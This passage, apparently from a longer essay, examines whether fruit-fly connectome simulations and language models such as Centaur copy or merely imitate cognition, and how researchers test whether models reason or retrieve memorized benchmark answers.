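Interventions, such as forcing a valve open or altering a slip, can help settle the first complaint but not the second, because Searle and Chalmers would expect the same result from every intervention. A critic who relies on Searle therefore doesn't strengthen the objection by showing that a machine takes shortcuts, and would have to make the same objection to a flawless software copy of a human brain.

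## A fly's wiring in software and a model trained on human choices

Nobody has yet made a flawless software copy of any brain. The most complete attempts copy the brain of a fruit fly, which is small enough for researchers to map neuron by neuron. Researchers start with the wiring and test whether it produces the right behavior. Centaur, a language model, starts with behavior. Its developers trained it to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then looked for similarities between its internal activity and human brain activity. The comparison doesn't assume that flies reason. The fly models show what copying a brain's organization takes in practice, and how easily an added part can produce behavior that viewers credit to the copied brain.

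### Running a wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how researchers made FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fly's brain. They stained the brain with heavy metals, sliced it thinly and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The result is a huge grid of numbers, in which the entry A_ij counts the synapses, or junctions, through which neuron j sends signals to neuron i. It is negative if those signals inhibit neuron i, making it less likely to fire.

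The grid leaves out how strongly each synapse acts, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each neuron responds electrically. Anyone who wants to run the map as a program has to measure these things or guess them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made almost the simplest guess possible and gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same properties. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which change as follows:

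dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

In the first equation, input raises the voltage, and without input the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. In the second, the input fades. V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, g_i changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 × A_ij millivolts. If v_i reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i fires and its voltage returns to −52. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The researchers took most of the values from earlier studies of flies and adjusted only the 0.275.

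When researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, activity spread in every run to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the network's size and mix of strengths the same, and MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The response therefore depended on the fly's own wiring.

The researchers could also intervene on living flies as they had on the model. They bred flies in which light switched on a chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 also caused extension. The model was therefore correct on 95 percent of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct on 87 percent. Across all 164 predictions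 the team tested, the model was correct on 91 percent, or 84 percent if this screen is excluded.

Some other predictions were harder to guess. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this, though the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it.

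The model's mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect if its targets are already silent. This may be why the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom, which inhibits other inhibitory neurons, would not trigger proboscis extension. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in living flies but not in the model. When the researchers blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. The model has no neuropeptides, which are chemical messengers that can act over long distances. It also has no hunger, and it cannot learn because its connection strengths never change.

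The fly model is at the spiking-neuron level in Sandberg and Bostrom's list. The Usnea neuron is evidence that some of a fly's feeding behavior depends on chemistry at a finer level than that. Chalmers's invariance argument would not cover this model, because the model leaves out part of the fly brain's organization as well as changing the material.

### An "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body and released a video of a fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement listed only four components: the connections, their strengths, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple neuron equations. It didn't describe a test that produced the 91 percent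 figure, which matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study. That study had no simulated body.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described more of the simulation's components. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the model's sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads the activity of only a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body; a living fly has more than 1,000. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and MN9 starts feeding. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The program also simulates the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

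Eon compares this arrangement to predicting where a car will go from the positions of its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The brain model can influence when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the trained controllers determine how its six legs move together, so a realistic walk is no evidence that the wiring is right. Eating in response to sugar is better evidence, because shuffling the connections in the original model almost always abolished MN9's response. Eon says that its results don't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behavior, and in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu says that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

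In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly's body to the wrong brain to show that realistic walking can be misleading. They used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The researchers then trained a separate network, called a decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding movements like those of real walking flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though the worm's brain did not evolve to control legs.

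Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires that matching outputs not come from the form of the output rule. The sphinx's decoder is an output rule that has learned to produce a fly's walk from a worm's internal states. Brunton and colleagues go further and say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. This is plausible, but they hadn't tested it, and one reviewer asked them to try random and shuffled wiring. Two other reviewers pointed out that the worm's wiring might contribute a rhythm, since wriggling and walking are both rhythmic. So the experiment establishes that realistic walking doesn't require a fly's brain, but not that the worm's wiring contributed nothing.

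### The demonstrations of September 2026

Eon's simulation needed a makeshift link between brain and body partly because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. On September 3, 2026, an international consortium published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, joined by an intact neck. Researchers can use it to follow a path from the eyes to the neurons that control the legs. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor.

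Within days, people had posted videos of the fly's brain playing the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. In Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), the developer of the Doom project explains that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a learning signal. The wiring between neurons comes from a fly, but the developer had to supply the links from the game to the neurons and from the neurons back to the game.

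Mineault examined the demonstrations with public source code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber project's developer said that it was overtrained on a single track and didn't work on others. Such a system can perform well with little use of its visual input, because the blocks arrive in the same order every time. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used training to change the connectome itself. Mineault finds this cool but says "the connectome is beside the point".

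*FlyJack* is a blackjack game that uses the older FlyWire map, and its creator lists which parts are real. The player's total and the dealer's card set how fast certain smell neurons fire, and another type of smell neuron signals a usable ace. Activity then spreads through the fly's wiring, which training does not change. A trained readout scores the two options, taking another card or stopping, by multiplying the activity of neurons by adjustable weights and adding up the results. The creator animated the fly's leg gestures by hand.

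Evolution did not prepare flies for blackjack, so the strategy must come from training the readout. The wiring contributes by mixing a few input numbers into the activity of many neurons, which gives the readout more signals to use. But a random network might mix them just as well. Training the same readout on shuffled wiring and comparing the scores would test whether the fly's particular wiring helps.

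Other attempts failed. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes a model built on the male fly's map that did not get better at Pong. This doesn't count against the map, because a copy of a fly's organization should do what a fly does. If a simulation played Pong well, something other than its fidelity to the fly would have to explain it.

### A model of ten million choices

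Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is a language model trained on human choices and contains no copy of anyone's wiring. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each session as text. In one experiment, for example, participants decided whether to plant a tree in one of two gardens. The text describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points it earned.

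The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a human choice. Training therefore rewarded Centaur for giving a high probability to what a person did next, regardless of how it computed that probability.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

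| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. The second and third rows are strong evidence that Centaur wasn't simply looking up answers, since its training data had no sessions with the new magic-carpet story and none with exactly three machines. The result in the last row is less impressive. Binz and colleagues based that experiment on items from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the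 experiment kept that format, a model that gave all five an equal chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

In all these tests, Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices when it predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues agree that producing humanlike behavior is harder without this help, so they also had Centaur play on its own and fed its own choices back to it. In the horizon task, which measures how people balance trying out a slot machine against sticking with a good one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, some people repeat whatever earned a reward while others plan ahead, and Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of the two.

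*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports much worse results from the same kind of test. When the rewards in a task switched from one option to the other, Centaur sometimes failed to switch its choices at all, while the original Llama behaved more like the process that had generated the data. In the horizon task, Centaur also failed to change its behavior according to how many choices remained, which is the effect the task is named for. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because a system can score about as well as people and explore about as much without exploring at the same moments or for the same reasons. But the horizon task was designed to reveal the timing of exploration, so the second result is better evidence of whether Centaur works the way people do.

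### Brain scans and response times

Binz and colleagues also tested how well Centaur's internal activity could predict brain scans of people doing a decision task or reading sentences. As a control, they ran the same test on a model with the same architecture and random weights. Training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions, even though the training included no brain data.

Centaur's internal activity helps to predict people's brain scans, but this is still weak evidence of a shared organization. Anyone who learns from rewards has to keep some record of them, and so does any model that predicts such a person well. Activity in the model can therefore help to predict activity in the brain, even if the two update and use their records in completely different ways. The registers of an adding machine could also help to predict some of the brain activity of a person doing long multiplication,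 because both depend on the size of the numbers. The comparison also involved no intervention. Shiu and colleagues switched neurons on in the fly model and in the fly and compared the effects, but nobody has done anything comparable with Centaur and a person.

Response times raise a similar problem. People tend to take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took, and did so better than Llama's uncertainty or that of the cognitive models. But a separate statistical formula produced the predicted times, using this uncertainty as an input. The result shows that Centaur has a good estimate of which choices people find hard, but Centaur itself doesn't compute for longer on those choices.

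### What the critics found

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested Centaur outside the range of ordinary human performance. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Centaur had predicted human answers in such tests well, but Bowers (2025) reports that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly when he made the lists longer. It could also respond accurately in 1 millisecond when asked to, which no human can do.

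The second result mostly shows what Centaur writes when asked for a response time. The digit result is more revealing, because people's errors are part of the evidence for how their memory works. A language model can consult the whole list in its input while it writes, so it doesn't need anything like human short-term memory. It can learn to predict people's mistakes on lists of familiar length without having the limit that causes them, and the test with long lists distinguishes predicting the mistakes from having the limit.

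In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task a person is doing. They chose the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed its input in three ways. The first change deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round. The second replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. The third deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

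When the instructions were missing or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also did better on two of them when given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not truly understand the instructions.

The three conditions don't support this equally well. The record of the tree-planting task shows how many points a person would have earned by accepting the tree, so a careful reader could work out most of the missing instructions. The order to output J is also an imperfect test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and a record full of other key presses is good evidence that this participant isn't following the order. The condition with only key presses supports it best, because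 nobody could learn from the letters alone what the choices were about. Even so, Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was also using information about the task. The safest conclusion is that its high scores come from both patterns in the key presses and information about the task, and that a good score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

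Binz and colleagues have scaled back their own claims. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that a 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published paper was more cautious, calling such a model a first step towards a unified theory. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Binz suggests that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them with people, or to develop new theories. The first use requires Centaur to behave well on its own, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that it falls short there. The second requires less, since a model that predicts people better than existing theories can show psychologists that those theories are missing something, even if it works nothing like a person.

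Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behavior shows that a model shares their cognitive mechanisms. It doesn't show this, but "sans cognition" claims more than the evidence supports. Centaur still predicted people's choices in tasks altered to include magic carpets or a third slot machine, so it must do more than retrieve old sessions, and that processing could be organized differently from human cognition. The tests so far provide little evidence of how it is organized.

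### What would show a closer copy

On present evidence, Centaur imitates people's choices, and does so more accurately when its input includes what a person has just done. The 2024 fly model partly copies the brain's organization, at the level of neurons and synapse counts. There is good evidence that the copy is accurate for some feeding and grooming circuits, but little for the rest of the brain. Eon's fly adds a body to this model, but most of the new behavior depends on parts that don't come from the connectome.

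The most useful evidence for a fly model would come from fixing every trained part, then predicting what happens when researchers silence or activate neurons in a circuit nobody used to adjust the model. The real wiring should also do clearly better than shuffled wiring with the same added parts, which must be retrained for each version to keep the comparison fair. To reproduce more than fixed responses, the model would need connections that change with experience and chemical signals that change with hunger. Its predictions should then match both a hungry fly and a fed one, or a fly before and after training, without anyone adjusting the model in between.

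A first step would be to see whether Centaur, running on its own, makes the errors people make, such as forgetting more digits as a list grows. But further training could produce those errors without the human limit behind them, so researchers would also have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Suppose that, according to one theory, people keep an estimate of how much each slot machine pays and update it after every round. Researchers could look for that estimate inside Centaur, raise it for one machine, and see whether later choices shift by the predicted amount and whether the shift fades as new results come in. If so, Centaur would share the steps that the theory attributes to people. Psychologists would still need experiments on people to find out whether people go through those steps.

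## Language models on questions they may have seen

Centaur's developers gave it a third slot machine and a new cover story partly to check that it wasn't repeating old sessions. General-purpose language models need a similar check. Their developers train them on much of the public web, where people have posted many well-known tests with the answers, and a model can learn to predict the text of such a page by memorizing the answers. Researchers call this overlap between training text and test questions contamination. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists it among the field's recurring problems.

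No model could hold a complete table of replies, but a large one could store roughly a billion answers, so the answers to a thousand-question test would take up almost none of its capacity. A translation of a question in the training text, or a forum post that restates it, can also supply the answer, and a search for identical text would miss both.

Suppose a model has memorized a share m of a test and can work out a share s of the other questions. Its score will be

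m + (1 − m)s

If a model has memorized a fraction m of a test and can solve a fraction s of the rest, it will score s on new questions of the same difficulty, so the gap between its old and new scores is m(1 − s). A model that has memorized 30 percent of the test and can solve 60 percent of the rest would score 72 percent on the old questions and 60 percent on the new ones. If it could solve 95 percent of the rest, the scores would be 96.5 and 95 percent. A large gap is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a model that has memorized many answers can still show a small gap if it could have solved most of those questions anyway.

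### New questions and altered questions

Many early tests for memorization started from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The new problems matched the originals in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorized some of them. But even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so memorization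 accounted for only part of their scores.

Researchers can also alter the old questions. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The score of GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, hardly changed.

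The Apple researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. On such problems, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and by 17.5 even for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. These mistakes look more like a habit of using every number in the problem than like retrieval, since no stored answer would have had five kiwis subtracted from it. A child who had done many school exercises might pick up the same habit.

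In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven familiar tasks, each with an unfamiliar variant that changed the rules, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped or addition in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 gives nine again, so the answer is 100. A model that recited the ordinary sum would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

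GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although it could generally count in base 9. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 11 is no harder in principle than base 16, so the difference probably came from practice. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but relied heavily on procedures tied to familiar conditions. This is a fair reading, but a person who has carried digits in base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9, even without having memorized a table of two-digit sums. A drop after a change of rules therefore shows that a system depends on what it has practiced, but not whether it practiced a method or stored the answers.

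### Tracing answers to training documents

A more direct approach is to find out which training documents affected an answer. Removing a document and retraining the model would show whether the answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instead used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training.

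They applied it to 5 million training documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 questions that needed a short calculation, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. With the smaller model, they found it for 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the calculations. With the larger model, the figures were 37 percent and zero.

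The documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents contained a formula or computer code for the calculation. One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many examples, and it is hard to reconcile with retrieval of particular answers. The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training text, so the answers to the slope questions could have been elsewhere in it. But the answers to the factual questions turned up far more often in the same sample. The method does not show what the network does with the procedures in these documents.

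### Apple's puzzles

A yearly competition supplies new questions, so researchers don't have to write a matching set themselves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another study from Apple, notes that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. This could be because the models had seen the 2024 questions in training, or because the 2025 questions happened to suit people better than models. The researchers therefore turned to puzzles, which they could make gradually harder without changing the rules.

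The researchers used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers gave each puzzle to the models 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

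The models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned in writing before they answered. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they never succeeded. Near this point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

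In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment had measured something else. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 15-disk solution of 32,767 moves would need over 300,000 tokens, and the models could produce only 64,000. Some models had stopped partway and written that this was to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the researchers had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles.

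Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that most of the failures had come earlier. With eight disks, a solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. A model that was only cutting its answer short to save space would not have made an illegal move first. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers, but those flaws in the test do not explain the main result.

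Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they could state the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning. The program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times, so retrieval would explain this success better than it would explain the failure.

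Shojaee and colleagues also use Searle's Chinese room to reject programs as a test, arguing that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem. But Searle's argument would apply just as much to a model that wrote out all 255 moves correctly, so it gives no reason to prefer a list of moves to a program. Their better argument is that executing a known method reliably is a skill of its own, and the models lacked it.

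Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the failures to small errors that build up. They asked three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks labeled in random order so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. They also gave the models a rule for choosing the disk from the position of the rightmost 1 in the binary move number. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

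Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r were 0.0001, a model would be right 98 percent of the time at 50 moves, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. So a model could follow the same method throughout and still seem to fail suddenly as the number of moves grew. Across eight tasks and 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made the model follow one method, the formula worked.

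The fit shows that a sudden collapse is poor evidence that a model has run out of memorized answers. It doesn't prove that the models were following a method, since other processes could produce a similar curve. A steady noise rate also doesn't readily explain why Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve.

### Newer models on puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often dropped by more than 50 percentage points beyond a certain size. They had proposed that real algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually while pattern matching should fail abruptly, so they took the drop as a sign that the models relied on brittle shortcuts.

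Their own calculation for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it solves the whole puzzle for N disks with probability p^(2^N − 1). With p = 0.99, the chance of success is 73 percent for five disks, 28 percent for seven and 8 percent for eight. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a solver that follows the right method but gets one move in a hundred wrong will fail abruptly as disks are added.

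GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on logic puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports five attempts at each level.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last row is a reason not to infer too much from the others. GPT-5 failed all five easy Solo puzzles but solved nearly all the harder ones, so its failures had some cause besides difficulty. It wrote about 5,400 tokens on average on the hard Galaxies puzzles, compared with 17,800 on the normal ones, so the drop in effort that Apple's researchers noticed had not disappeared.

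Other results were much better. The Google DeepMind study *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on a version of Blocks World in which the model had to dig particular blocks out of their towers and stack them in a new one. In most of the experiments, each tower contained at most one of these goal blocks. Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, and so does adding a goal block to the new tower. If two goal blocks have seven and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks, while two conventional planning programs with a one-minute limit failed at about 25.

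In a second version, the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a network of numbered nodes, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Like base 9 in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, this tested whether the model depended on familiar conditions. Gemini still found shortest plans, though it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150. Stored solutions to Blocks World would have helped little, because the model would first have had to recognize the disguised puzzle and translate it.

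Gemini was less good at adapting its method. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, it solved about as many puzzles as before, but the share it solved in the fewest possible moves fell from 21 to 10 percent. The wasted moves suggest that it had a good method for separate towers and applied a cruder one when the towers interacted.

The length of Gemini's reasoning is a clue to its method, just as a calculator's response times are. Gemini used about 47 tokens for each action in the shortest plan, however long that plan was. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence of a step-by-step procedure. They don't explain how the model picks out the right tower from a shuffled list of facts, which they say would require access to its internal activity.

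### Answers that nobody had published

Problems with unpublished answers exclude retrieval better than puzzles with well-known solutions, and there are now stronger models than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations whose answers the contributing physicists had not published. Each would typically take a world expert on the topic up to about a day. Most of the answers were numbers that nobody could guess. The researchers gave the problems to agents, which are language models with tools for running programs and, in one version of the test, searching the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it.

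Some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that an answer leaked into training data. But there is good evidence that leaks don't explain the score. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that Astra had been right and that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors, which a model that had retrieved those solutions would have repeated.

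One problem concerned a four-dimensional model of black holes, and a published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. Two weaker agents, running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, although they didn't apply in four dimensions. Astra adapted the equations and got the right number. The problem therefore worked like a research-level version of an altered GSM8K question.

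Astra's success also depended on memory. It solved only three fewer problems without web search, although many of the problems required detailed formulas from the literature. For one problem, the researchers say that a human could not have understood the notation without looking up an earlier paper. They infer that the best models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Recalling a formula doesn't undermine the test, because the model still has to use it to work out the answer, just as the schoolbook machine uses a stored table of one-digit products to multiply 47 by 36.

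In mathematics, the case against retrieval is even stronger, because a problem is open only if nobody has published a solution. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

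OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in a single day that October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372 results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. OpenAI supplied complete proofs, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, for 42 percent of the 372. Only 78 results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying one candidate after another. Most of the others had to prove something about infinitely many cases.

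The model did draw on what people had written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a technique from his own work in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another that is easier to handle. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and remarks that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. Applying a published technique to a problem where nobody had thought to try it is different from looking up the solution.

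### What the answers leave open

The mathematical results rule out retrieval of whole solutions for a large class of problems, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model found its proofs. It might follow one promising idea to the end, or try thousands of combinations of known techniques and keep one that works. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is far too few for a blind search but enough for a great many attempts. OpenAI published a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Even a full record of what the model wrote would not necessarily show what its network computed.

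Maze puzzles present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with a moderate amount of written reasoning and 15 with none. It was evidently not just recalling the solutions, since recall would have needed little reasoning. But a high score "does not imply visual planning", in the words of the paper's subtitle. A person usually looks at the picture and sees a route, whereas a model can turn the picture into a grid and search it square by square, as an ordinary program would. This alternative organization would produce a route that looks the same.

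We also can't infer much about how a model answers old problems from its success on new ones. Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, but in one of its failures it used the starting values from a related paper it had found online instead of those in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web access. A system that can work out an answer may still use someone else's when one is available, so a researcher who wants to know how it handled a particular question has to test that question.

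Even then, the answers may not show which method the model used, just as correct products don't show whether they came from the schoolbook machine or the adding machine.

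## How trained networks add numbers

Researchers can read and change any number inside a network, which sometimes lets them find out which method it uses. Addition is a good test case because the schoolbook method is well known and a network that relies on a partial table of sums fails on pairs missing from the table. The networks that researchers have examined most closely use neither method.

### From stored pairs to rotations

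In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113, or 37. The researchers trained the networks on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest.

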